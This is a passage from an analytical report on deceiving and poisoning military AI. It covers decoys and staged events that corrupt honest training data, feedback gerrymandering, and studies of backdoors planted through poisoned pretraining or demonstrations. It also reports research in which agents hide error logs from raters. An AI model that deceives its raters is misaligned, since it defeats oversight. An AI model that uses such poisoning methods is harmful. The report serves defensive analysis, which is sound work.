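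where the extra cost is how much more the route costs than the cheapest one to that destination. Suppose a convoy's first few turns waste four minutes if it is going to A and none if it is going to B. If the two depots seemed equally likely beforehand and α is 1, the odds are now about 55 to 1 in favour of B. An observer who expects tricks might set α to 4, and the odds fall to less than 3 to 1. A detour then misleads this observer much less, but an honest convoy on its way to B reveals much less as well.

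### Prediction, training and norms

The damage from a false inference depends on how the army uses it. Nearly all the studies address the most immediate use, which is predicting what the opponent will do next. Their observers choose a computer to attack, anticipate a radar's response or guess a destination. A wrong prediction may lead to deaths, but analysts can often discover the error, for example when an expected convoy does not appear.

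An army could also put the inferred goals into a simulated enemy and train its own machines against it. Suppose analysts conclude from the eighty empty convoys that the enemy values both depots equally. A patrol drone trained against this simulated enemy would learn to divide its time between the two roads, and might continue long after the empty convoys had stopped. The error would then be part of the drone's learned policy, and people might not connect it with a month of old footage.

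None of the studies trained a machine against an opponent model built from deceptive behaviour. Chirra and colleagues come closest, because they worked out the best policy for the inferred reward and then scored it on the true one. This policy scored almost as well as the true optimum when the observed machine had only randomised its behaviour, but misleading behaviour lowered the score. False goals can therefore worsen a policy built on them, although the policy in this test pursued those goals itself rather than fighting an opponent thought to hold them.

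The supply vehicle uses the method for a different reason, to learn how to behave on the road by watching friendly drivers, or perhaps civilians. Most of them have no wish to mislead it, so an opponent would have to mingle with them or change what they react to. The studies do not cover this case, in which the opponent would control only part of what the vehicle sees. In their experiments, the deceiver controls everything the observer sees.

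The size of that share matters a lot, as it does with demonstrations and preference labels. Suppose the army wants to know which roads residents consider safe. Its cameras have recorded ten civilian cars, eight on the ridge road and two on the valley road. Six more cars on the valley road would make the two roads look equally safe. If the cameras had recorded 10,000 cars in the same proportions, it would take 6,000 more.

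### What the deceiver has to pay and know

The results partly support the reasonable objection that armies cannot keep up strange behaviour for long. The network kept at least 98 per cent of its reward and the radar lost little, but both could change their behaviour without moving anything heavy. Physical detours were sometimes very burdensome, and the convoy commander had to run 80 per cent more trips to hide one preference. An army must also continue the deception for as long as the observer keeps recording honest behaviour, because the number of false trips needed grows with the number of real ones. Deception is likely to be easiest for an army that already has spare vehicles or decoys, or several routes that are almost equally good.

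Having to guess which algorithm the observer uses is less of an obstacle for the deceiver. The policies that Kim and colleagues computed worked against all three of their algorithms, though this could be expected because the three are closely related and all rely on average features. Chirra and colleagues designed their method without reference to any particular algorithm, and Liu and colleagues misled people as well as software. Radar masking is more demanding because the radar needs the opponent's method to calculate its responses. A deceiver also needs some idea of which features the observer records, since empty convoys, for example, will not mislead analysts who count only fuel tankers.

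The most serious objection is that real observers have other sources, such as intercepted messages, prisoners and satellite images of the depots. The experiments hardly test this, because their observers had little evidence except behaviour. The one partial exception is the observer that learned the true destination after every journey, which was enough to gradually weaken every fixed deception. In the convoy example, even an imperfect second source would help. If an informant at depot B identified half of the 80 empty convoys, the analysts could remove those 40 from the count. The split would then be 90 to 50 and the inferred gap about 0.6, which is well short of the true 2.2 but enough to show that the commander still prefers A.

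## What happens when honest people give feedback on events that were staged?

Sending out empty convoys misleads enemy analysts about a commander's goals, and similar staging can mislead the people who train an army's machines. The machines then learn something false even though drivers steer sensibly, operators judge in good faith and the software stores everything correctly.

### From an honest reaction to a false lesson

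Suppose an opponent puts up mine-warning signs along the ridge road, where there are no mines. An army driver sees the signs and takes the river road, while the software records the camera images, position and steering. Behaviour cloning then trains the supply vehicle to make the same turn in the same situation.

What the vehicle learns depends on whether the recorded images show the signs. If they do, the policy may learn to avoid roads with such signs, which is what the army would want near a real minefield. But the opponent can then divert the vehicle elsewhere with a few more signs. If the driver heard about the mines over the radio, the images show only an empty road, and the policy may associate the detour with the place. It could then keep turning off there long after engineers had found the road safe. If inverse reinforcement learning attributed the detour to the driver's dislike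 of open ground, the vehicle would avoid other ridges too.

One staged event can also affect many records. Someone who tampers with files has to alter each record, but signs left up for a month influence every driver who passes. If all 30 drivers who reach the junction turn off, the data contains no example of driving straight on to counter the false lesson.

Preference labels can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a patrol drone searches for rocket launchers, and an operator compares two clips. In clip A the drone reports a launcher in an open field, and in clip B it searches a line of trees. For illustration, let a report of a real launcher be worth 3, a report of a dummy −1 and the search 1. An operator who is 90 per cent sure that the launcher is real values clip A at

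0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.6

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this operator prefers clip A with probability σ(2.6 − 1), or about 83 per cent. If the launcher is a dummy, an operator who knew this would prefer clip A only about 12 per cent of the time. The reward model learns from the choices people actually make, so it gives a high score to reporting such objects, and reinforcement learning makes the drone report them more often.

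One mistaken label need not do any harm. If nine out of ten launchers in open fields are real, an operator who is 90 per cent confident is right on average, and the drone should report them. More generally, if a share q of them is real, a report is worth

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

This is more than the value of searching the trees only if q is above one half. The lesson becomes false when the share of launchers in the open that are real falls below half while the operators' confidence stays above half. With 20 real launchers in the open, the opponent would need more than 20 dummies to bring the share below half. If it hid 15 of the real ones, five would remain in the open and six dummies would be enough.

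### Decoys that worked

Armies have fooled trained observers with decoys in recent exercises and in war. In the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, the Blue Force fired at night on the Red Force's artillery, and plumes rose from batteries it seemed to have destroyed. As Blue began moving to avoid return fire, exercise control called a halt and revealed that Blue had lost more than half its fire units. According to Defense One, Red had set out dummy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. By firing at these decoys, Blue had exposed its positions.

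The explanation comes from the Red commander, who had reason to make the ruse sound clever. It also does not distinguish errors by Blue's officers from errors by their AI-assisted targeting. Still, the exercise shows how staged evidence could pass for success. If software had counted each plume as a hit, it would have rewarded the barrage until the controllers intervened, and in a real battle there would have been no controllers to reveal the ruse.

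The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (2025) describes a similar deception by an American brigade in Germany in early 2025. The brigade placed radio emitters beside inflatable guns. The opposing force detected the signals and sent a drone or a scout to confirm that the guns were there. This check did not expose the deception, because the brigade had staged what the drone or scout would see as well as the signals. The opposing force fired at the decoys on three occasions, and the brigade's radars tracked the shells back to the opposing guns.

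In Ukraine, wooden decoys of American HIMARS rocket launchers deceived Russian forces in the summer of 2022. Russian drones spotted the decoys and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea. Within a few weeks the decoys had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles, a senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post, which also reviewed photographs of the decoys. An American diplomat said Russia had by then claimed to have hit more HIMARS than Ukraine had received. The United States had sent 16 and said all were accounted for.

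The number of missiles comes from one anonymous official, and Russian commanders may also have exaggerated. But if the drone crews believed what they saw, their reports were honest. A model trained on those reports would have learned to treat wooden launchers as valuable targets.

Russia uses decoys too. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that China is supplying it with a growing number of inflatable models meant to attract Ukrainian drones. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons that Russian troops had left in plain sight near real ones they had hidden much better. In the launcher example, this combination means an opponent needs fewer dummies. Russian troops have also put mannequins in trenches, according to Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers'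 to fool Ukrainian drones*. A Ukrainian crew that hit one could submit genuine video to the ePoints scheme in good faith. If the reviewers were fooled as well, the mistake would enter the strike database as a verified result.

Radio calls can be staged too. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake one from a command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025, because the Ukrainians knew that Russian forces were listening. Even a perfect transcript of that call would mislead anyone who learned from it.

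### Counting tanks in Kosovo

These accounts come mostly from the side that did the deceiving. The Kosovo war of 1999 offers a rarer kind of evidence, because NATO could inspect the sites of its own strikes afterwards. Its aircraft had bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, generally from medium altitude, while Yugoslav forces hid their vehicles and set out decoys. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, compares three counts of the damage to Yugoslav forces in Kosovo:

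| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The counts measure slightly different things. NATO counted vehicles it had damaged or destroyed, while Newsweek counted wrecks found by a survey team. Newsweek's 14 also leaves out self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, investigators found 14 destroyed tanks and 12 destroyed self-propelled guns, for a total of 26.

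NATO had examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* gives the results:

| Finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle found on site | 26 |
| Hit confirmed from several sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |

If a developer had used these 181 reports as examples of success, at least 5 per cent would have shown attacks on decoys. The share would have been 38 per cent if all the unconfirmed targets were also decoys, but many were probably misses or real hits that left no trace. Duplicate reports were twice as common as known decoys, so the data would also have contained many errors not caused by deception.

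Some of the confirmed hits may also have been on decoys. NATO accepted a pilot's report if one other source supported it, and that source could be cockpit video. A decoy that fooled the pilot might also look real on the video. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) reports that 55 per cent of confirmed strikes on all kinds of target relied on a single additional source.

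The dispute is mainly about what happened to the missing vehicles. The magazine defends NATO's figures, pointing out that the survey team was studying the effects of munitions and reached some sites three months after the strikes, when Yugoslav forces had had time to remove anything they could repair. NATO said its evidence included marks left by tanks being dragged away. But according to *Disjointed War*, the survey team found no drag marks, and the Yugoslav army had few heavy transporters and was under constant threat from the air. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations showed only nine fewer tanks after the war, though they may have been untruthful. The RAND study concludes that the true figure remains uncertain but that the strikes probably destroyed few vehicles outright.

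Phil Haun, an American pilot who flew 28 missions in the war, later checked some of his own reports. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes an attack on a barn near the village of Viti. Intelligence had reported tanks in the village, and heavy tracks led from freshly dug earthworks to the barn. The barn burned with an unusual yellowish-green smoke, as had a building his squadron strafed the day before, which was said to contain military vehicles. He believed for more than a decade that the strike had succeeded. When he visited in 2010, the owners told him that Serbian troops had removed their tanks the day before the attack and that the barn had held a tractor, a car and 60 sheep.

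Nobody staged this event, but it shows how long an honest mistake can last when nobody inspects the result. On Haun's other visits, witnesses broadly confirmed his reports where he had seen the target directly, and some said that damaged vehicles had been towed away. He visited only six sites and calls the evidence anecdotal.

Haun also notes that pilots in Kosovo had plenty of bombs and few targets, so they often attacked anything that might be real. They thought it better to waste some bombs than to let a tank escape. An attack on a decoy therefore did not always mean that the pilot had been fooled. Inverse reinforcement learning could wrongly infer from such attacks that pilots valued hitting decoys, unless the model included the pilots' doubts about which targets were real.

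If analysts rely on one kind of sensor, a decoy only has to fool that kind. In *Battle Damage Assessment* (2005), Diehl and Sloan report that analysts in a 2002 exercise in Korea judged damage almost exclusively from images, although the simulation could have supplied reports from more than 50 other sources, such as intercepted signals.

### When the rater sees only part of the picture

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. It assumes that a rater forms a belief about the unseen part and judges each behaviour by its expected value, as the drone operator did with the launcher. The Bradley-Terry formula still describes the rater's choices, but with these expected values in place of the true ones. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats the expected values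 as true. If the same events always look the same to the rater, and comparisons are unlimited, the optimal policy under RLHF is the one that looks best to the rater on average. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

Their main theorem concerns cases where the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The reasoning starts from a simple identity:

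apparent value = true value + overrating − underrating

In such a case, the policy that looks best appears to perform better than the truly best policy but actually performs worse. It must therefore be overrated more than the truly best policy, underrated less, or both. The paper calls it deceptive inflation when overrating increases, and overjustification when the policy reduces underrating at the expense of real performance.

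The patrol drone would show deceptive inflation if its policy was to report every visible launcher and most of them were dummies. It would show overjustification if it circled a real launcher until the operator had a perfect view, and was shot down as a result.

Under the theory, partial views can be harmless. A rater who knew exactly how the policy and the environment worked could fill in the gaps correctly on average, but the researchers consider this unrealistic. Moderate doubt can also be enough to prevent harm. In a small simulation, they trained a software agent that could hide error messages when an installation failed. The agent learned to hide them only if the simulated rater thought it unlikely enough that a clean log concealed a failure. Its behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted. In another task, when the rater was too suspicious, the agent produced long, unwanted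 logs to prove that it had done the work.

In the installation task, the agent creates the false impression, whereas on a battlefield the opponent does. The theory also covers cases where the policy has no control over the misleading part of the scene, but it assumes that the policy sees everything the rater misses. A drone may be no better at recognising a dummy than its operator, in which case it would repeat the operator's mistake. A drone whose heat sensor could tell dummies from real launchers might do worse, though no experiment has tested this. If it earned the same reward for both, it would have an incentive to look for whichever was easier to find, which would often be the dummies.

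Knowing that the rater was uncertain does not always solve the problem. If the operator cannot tell real launchers from dummies, the labels reveal only the average value of the two. In the earlier example that average was 2.6, which fits a value of 3 for a real launcher and −1 for a dummy. But it fits 2 and 8 equally well:

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6

The army cannot settle which is right by collecting more labels of the same kind. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty "ambiguity" and show that it can lead to an arbitrarily bad policy. In other cases the labels contain enough information. When the researchers gave the software the correct model of the rater's beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had failed.

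### Later work on raters' beliefs

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) attributes part of the problem to giving the reward model the whole record when the rater saw only part of it. Giving the reward model only what the rater saw removes this mismatch. In the launcher example, however, the labels would still reflect the operator's misplaced confidence.

*RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem can arise whenever raters are uncertain, whether about the past or about what will happen next, and that judgements of outcomes they have already experienced should be harder to influence. But as Haun's barn shows, the person giving the judgement may not learn the outcome for years.

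Raters' preferences also depend on what they believe the machine can do. In a study for *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a single video intended to change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly shifted their preferences. An opponent might produce a similar effect by repeatedly making a supply vehicle fail in front of its operators, for example by jamming it at one crossing. The operators could then honestly prefer that it avoid crossings it was able to handle. This is a guess based on the study, which did not involve an adversary.

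### Choosing who judges what

Honest feedback can mislead a machine even if every event is real and every rater understands it. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) studied a manipulator who runs feedback collection and decides only who judges which item. Nobody lies or alters a label. Each person judges the same number of items as before, and each item gets the same number of judges, with the same demographic mix where the rules require one.

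The method works because people differ in what they object to. Suppose Alice would call 80 per cent of a chatbot's health answers unsafe, but only 30 per cent of its political ones. Bob would call 40 per cent of the health answers and 60 per cent of the political ones unsafe. If Alice judges a political answer and Bob a health answer, the expected number of unsafe verdicts is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If they swap, it is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The manipulator gains nothing from choosing what to assign to a person who is equally strict about everything, because that person's expected number of unsafe verdicts stays the same.

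The researchers used existing judgements of chatbot safety from 104 people in one dataset and 144 in another. A manipulator who knew each person's past judgements, but not their verdicts on the new items, assigned three people to each item so as to raise the number of unsafe verdicts. A language model trained on the results then judged answers it had not seen. The table compares it with models trained on neutral assignments:

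| Test | Change in answers flagged as unsafe, in percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, first split | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Smaller dataset, second split | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Larger dataset, 144 training items | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger dataset, 432 training items | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The effect varied greatly between two splits of the same dataset. This may be partly because an answer is flagged only when its score crosses a threshold, so a moderate shift in scores can change the result for many answers or very few. The last estimate is not distinguishable from zero, and an earlier comparison with different neutral assignments had the opposite sign, at −5.5 points.

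The results were more consistent for ratings of danger in road videos, which are closer to what a supply vehicle would need. Forty-eight people had rated the videos, and the manipulator tried to push a model's scores up or down. On average, the scores rose by 3.6 points or fell by 3.5 on a 100-point scale. The share of videos rated as highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points or fell by 9.5.

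The manipulator needed detailed knowledge of the raters. With 288 past ratings per person, the gap between the upward and downward models was 7 points. With only 16, it was 2.3 points, and knowing who had given the ratings made no clear difference. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled which past ratings went with which videos. When a neutral rule fixed half of the assignments in advance, the gap fell to 2.8 points.

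### What an outside opponent could imitate

Unlike this manipulator, an enemy across the front line could not assign clips to raters or make sure that each rater kept the same workload, and it would not normally have their past judgements. The experiments held the items fixed and changed who judged them, whereas an enemy would mainly change which events the army saw. The measured effects therefore do not show how much an enemy could achieve, and what follows is inference.

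The opponent could influence who recorded an event by choosing where to stage it. Suppose drivers in one unit had survived an ambush and now turned back whenever they saw a parked car, while drivers in another unit drove past carefully. If the opponent parked cars on the first unit's road, it would produce many honest demonstrations of turning back. It could learn the drivers' habits by watching the road, although the weak results with 16 past ratings suggest it might have to watch for a long time.

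It could also control which events were visible. Suppose armed men stand in half of the crowds at a checkpoint. Raters prefer driving past in 90 per cent of comparisons when a crowd looks harmless, and in 10 per cent when they can see weapons. If the reward model cannot distinguish the two kinds of crowd, it learns an average preference of 50 per cent. Now suppose the opponent keeps its armed men away while drones are filming, so that nine out of ten recorded crowds are harmless. The average becomes

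0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent

The crowds in the footage are all real, and the raters have judged them correctly. The vehicle still learns to drive past crowds when no drone is watching, even though they may contain armed men.

Once the army has the recordings, developers may weaken the effect by adding material from other sectors or choosing raters with different views. A contractor who schedules the raters would have far more control and could use their past judgements much as the manipulator in the experiments did.

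## Which battlefield conditions make these attacks easier, and which make them harder?

An attacker has to get false evidence into an army's data, have it selected for training, and have it change the policy before anyone finds and removes it. Conditions at the front affect each of these steps, but no published study has measured their effects in a military training programme. This section relies on studies of language models and robot arms, and on simple arithmetic, so its conclusions about war are inferences.

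### Small, fresh batches

Suppose an opponent gets 50 staged records into the supply vehicle's data. If the army retrains the policy from scratch on an archive of a million records, the staged ones make up 0.005 per cent of the training data. If it updates the policy every night on the latest 2,000 records, they make up 2.5 per cent, which is 500 times as much and slightly more than the 2.31 per cent that was enough to plant a backdoor in the racing game.

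When an attack teaches a lesson without a hidden cue, the staged records' share of all records of the same situation matters most. Suppose the nightly batch contains 60 honest records of drivers going straight on at a junction and 50 staged records of drivers turning off. The staged records are 45 per cent of the evidence about that junction, and 11 more would give them a majority. An archive with the same mix would hold 30,000 honest records of the junction, so 50 staged ones would have little effect. The minimum number of label flips needed to attack DPO likewise grows with the number of honest labels.

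An army may still prefer small batches, because last month's driving may be a poor guide to this month's front.

### When the count matters and when the share does

A cue changes this arithmetic. In the simplified policy used earlier, σ(f(s) + w·c), a record without the cue has c = 0 and leaves the weight w unchanged. Honest records therefore do not compete directly with the false association, however many there are. The weight grows each time training encounters a marked record:

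encounters = training steps × records per step × share of marked records

If training goes through all the data once, the model processes each of 50 marked records once, whether the dataset holds 2,000 records or a million, so the number of marked records is what matters. But if engineers fix the length of training at, say, 100,000 readings of a record, 2,500 of those readings are of marked records in the smaller dataset and only five in the larger one, because the total now depends on the marked records' share of the data.

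*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, is the best-known evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. The researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest one's. The number also mattered more than the share when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

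The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour measured straight after initial training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic later training. In a related experiment, further clean training gradually weakened the attack.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran a harder test and got a less alarming result. They poisoned the initial training of a four-billion-parameter model, then used clean training to turn it into an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a malicious command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the earlier figure, the agent did so on 1.4 per cent of test prompts, even though a prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the rate was 20 per cent. These were single runs, so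 the exact figures are uncertain, but no fixed number of poisoned documents seems to be enough for every behaviour.

Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to corrupt, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a smaller one. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), however, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues taught models to favour one company over another and found that the larger model kept less of the effect after clean fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent.

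For general damage, the share is the better guide. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predicted clean text after training on partly corrupted text. The loss of quality, Δ, approximately followed

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. An opponent who merely wants the supply vehicle to drive badly should therefore benefit more from small batches than one who wants to plant a hidden response.

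### Why robots may differ

A count of documents does not translate directly into a count of drives. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) cites figures of 22,900 recordings and 10.6 million frames for a community collection on LeRobot, a public platform for robot learning. That is about 460 frames per recording, so a single false drive could supply hundreds of false examples. The US Army robot, however, learned each task from a dozen drives or fewer, and a threshold of 250 would be meaningless for a dataset that small.

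Bühler and Schutera trained a physical robot arm to pick up a Lego brick, using 320 honest recordings. Three false recordings were enough to make it fail every time a trigger word appeared in its instructions. With one false recording, it succeeded in 6.7 per cent of trials with the trigger word, compared with 27.8 per cent for an arm trained only on honest recordings. Without the trigger word, the success rate stayed at about 50 per cent. The false behaviour was simple, since the arm only had to move to a fixed position.

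More complicated behaviour was harder to plant. With 1 per cent of demonstrations poisoned, the two earlier attacks that Huang and colleagues tested made the robot complete a different task in only 8 to 18 per cent of runs on average, depending on the model, partly because honest demonstrations dominated the training. Success rose with the poisoned share, but the number of false demonstrations rose too, so the result does not show whether the share or the number mattered. Bühler and Schutera also varied only the number of false recordings, and they consider it an open question whether a constant number would be enough in larger robot datasets.

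A robot's cue varies more between appearances than a phrase in a document does, and that alone might mean an attacker needs more examples.

### Retraining before the facts are in

Rapid retraining shortens the time a reviewer has to catch a false record. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) corrupted a chatbot safety filter by poisoning 1 per cent of its training data. The filter was of a kind designed to be retrained quickly on newly seen attacks. The US Army robot retrained in at most 30 seconds, which leaves no time for a second person to check the record. But fast retraining also helps the defender, who can replace a bad policy within hours once somebody notices the problem.

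Noticing it depends on ground truth, meaning what really happened, established independently of the data. Suppose an opponent adds 50 staged records every night, and the army exposes and deletes each one after a fixed delay:

staged records in the data = 50 × delay in nights

The data always contain 150 staged records if the delay is three nights, and 4,500 if it is 90 nights, about the time between the Pentagon's count of tank losses in Kosovo and NATO's revised one. If the army keeps all its honest records for the same period, the longer delay makes the number of staged records thirty times larger without changing their share of the data. A long delay should therefore be especially useful to an attack that depends on the number of staged records. It also leaves the false lesson in use for longer, and if the army trains on the vehicles' own journeys, every trip along the river road may add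 to the evidence for taking it.

Real changes in enemy tactics make false ones harder to recognise. Let r be the chance that a real change produces a sudden shift in the records in a given month, and s the chance that staging does. If the two never coincide, then

P(staged | sudden shift) = s / (s + r)

In a quiet month, when genuine new behaviour (r) and staged events (s) each account for 2 per cent of records, an analyst should consider an unusual record as likely to be staged as genuine. If the enemy is adapting quickly and r rises to 18 per cent, the probability of staging falls to 10 per cent, even though the enemy is staging events just as often. The analyst cannot discard all unusual records, because some show the new tactics that the army most needs to learn. When Russian forces pulled vehicles back from the front, for example, a filter that rejected unfamiliar footage would have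 rejected genuine footage of the withdrawal.

Change also causes problems for the deceiver. If an opponent has tricked a vehicle into learning to take the river road, this no longer helps once the opponent's troops have left the river.

### Missing records and shared ones

Jamming can change the proportion of staged records without adding any. Brookings' *AI in the aether* explains that drones and commanders depend on radio signals, which armies contest through electronic warfare. Suppose there are 200 honest records of a bridge and 50 staged ones, so 20 per cent are staged. If jamming stops 160 of the honest records from reaching the army, 56 per cent of the remaining records are staged.

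The closest experimental evidence concerns policies trained by reinforcement learning on recorded data. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), policies earned significantly less reward as rare decision patterns disappeared from the dataset. That attacker edited the data, but a jammer can only block transmissions in one place or on one frequency for a time, and may block the staged records too. If the vehicle stores its recordings and uploads them at the depot, jamming only delays them.

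Pooling data between allies gives an attacker more ways in. If each of ten partners independently has a 5 per cent chance of letting false records through, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

The other partners' honest records also dilute the false ones. This should protect the pool reasonably well against a broad distortion, whose effect depends on the share of false records, but less well against a hidden cue.

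Diluting poisoned data with clean data can even make an attack succeed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples that all contained the same name and were meant to make the model answer in German whenever it saw that name. It never did. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind without the name, it did so 72 per cent of the time. Their explanation is that the model could not tell from the poisoned examples alone whether the German went with the name or with the task, and the clean examples showed that it did not go with the task.

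An ally's recordings could therefore look harmless when engineers test them separately but plant a backdoor once engineers add them to the pool. Clarke and colleagues found this effect in language models and a small image classifier, but did not test robots. The effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data did not produce it.

### What the attacker cannot see or control

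Much false evidence would never reach training at all. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment planted on a web page would end up in a language model's training data. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comment sections, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the extraction of text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Planted adverts could not work because the software did not extract their text.

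A similar chain applies to staged events. Suppose that the army films one in ten, uploads half of the recordings and selects a fifth of those for training. Only 1 per cent of the events would reach the training data, so an opponent would have to stage 5,000 to place 50 records. No unit could stage that many ambushes, though software can post comments by the hundred thousand. A decoy left in place for a month is much more likely to be recorded and selected, because every patrol that passes may film it.

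The attacker also has trouble telling whether the attack worked. Researchers can retrain a model and measure the result, but an attacker sees only a few vehicles on the road. Suppose the supply vehicle used to take the river road on 30 per cent of its journeys and now takes it on 50 per cent. The attacker would have to watch about 40 journeys to be reasonably confident that the rate had changed, and would still not know why.

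This limits what an adaptive opponent can do. The most successful deceptive traveller, for example, relied on learning the observer's guesses after every journey. According to Breaking Defense (2019), an adversary who sees enough of an AI system's inputs and outputs can work out what its algorithms do. At a front line, an adversary sees only some of the outputs and usually very little of the inputs.

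Without feedback, an opponent cannot tell whether it has picked an easy target. In image-recognition tests, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found that some images were harder to poison than others, and the difference became clearer as the attack budget shrank. Average success rates may therefore be a poor guide to a particular checkpoint.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks of this kind on military AI. It can keep intruders away from the data files, but it can't stop an enemy from acting deceptively in front of a camera.

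Human review has a similar limit. If reviewers examine 5 per cent of records at random, they have a 92 per cent chance of examining at least one of 50 false records. If they recognise only a tenth of the false records they examine, the chance of catching any falls to 22 per cent. The chance would probably be even lower for staged events, because the recording contains no mistake.

### RAND's doubts and the lesson of electronic warfare

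The most detailed sceptical case is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the American research organisation RAND. It examines attempts to hide military objects from AI and concludes that they pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. It does not cover poisoning and leaves decoys for future work, so only part of its argument applies to corrupted training data.

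Physical conditions made it considerably harder to fool detection software. Researchers put specially designed coloured patches on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches had reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests, but on real footage they stopped working once the drone was above roughly 100 feet. To work from a realistic distance, a patch might have to be as large as a football field. Even a patch that worked on 99 per cent of frames would let the software identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames per second. Poisoning avoids this problem of occasional detection because the attacker does not have to keep fooling the software after training. But an attacker who uses empty convoys or dummy launchers still needs the money and effort to deploy them.

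Some measures also hurt the side that uses them. Static added to a radio message can stop enemy software from identifying the speaker, but too much prevents the intended listener from understanding the message. The researchers found that a modest amount was enough to confuse the software, so the loss of clarity may be tolerable. Diverting real troops or vehicles from their tasks to stage a deception would be harder to justify.

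Keeping the model secret helped the defender only slightly in a test with a simple image classifier. An attacker who knew everything about the model reduced its accuracy by 65 percentage points, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it by 55. Among poisoning attacks, the starting-pose attack by Guo and colleagues worked about equally well whichever model they had used to develop it, but Huang and colleagues assumed full access to the model when they refined their cue. An opponent who stages events does not need to know the model's internals, but does need to guess which records the army keeps and which models it trains on them.

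Zhang and colleagues at RAND compare the problem to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. The advantage went to the side that was quickest to recognise that a system no longer worked, withdraw it and issue a replacement. For AI, they estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours. The time needed to detect an attack varies widely because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

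Retraining can be a quick and effective repair. In one experiment, researchers placed metal reflectors on vehicles, which cut a radar-image detector's score from 57 to 32 per cent. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, it scored 56 per cent. The researchers also point out that decoys, once recognised, give the defender examples to train on.

Poisoning weakens this comparison in two ways. First, a corrupted policy may work normally for months, so detection is likely to be the slowest step. An army that can replace its software overnight gains little if it takes a year to discover that the launchers were wooden decoys. Second, retraining repairs the policy only if engineers know which records to leave out.

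The table applies these conditions to four kinds of attack. Most entries are inferences, not measurements.

| Condition | Altered demonstrations | Altered preferences | Deceptive behaviour | Staged events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fresh batches | Easier | Easier | Easier | Easier |
| Rapid retraining with little review | Easier | Easier | Little effect | Easier |
| Late ground truth | Easier | Easier | Easier | Much easier |
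| Real change in tactics | Slightly easier | Slightly easier | Easier | Easier |
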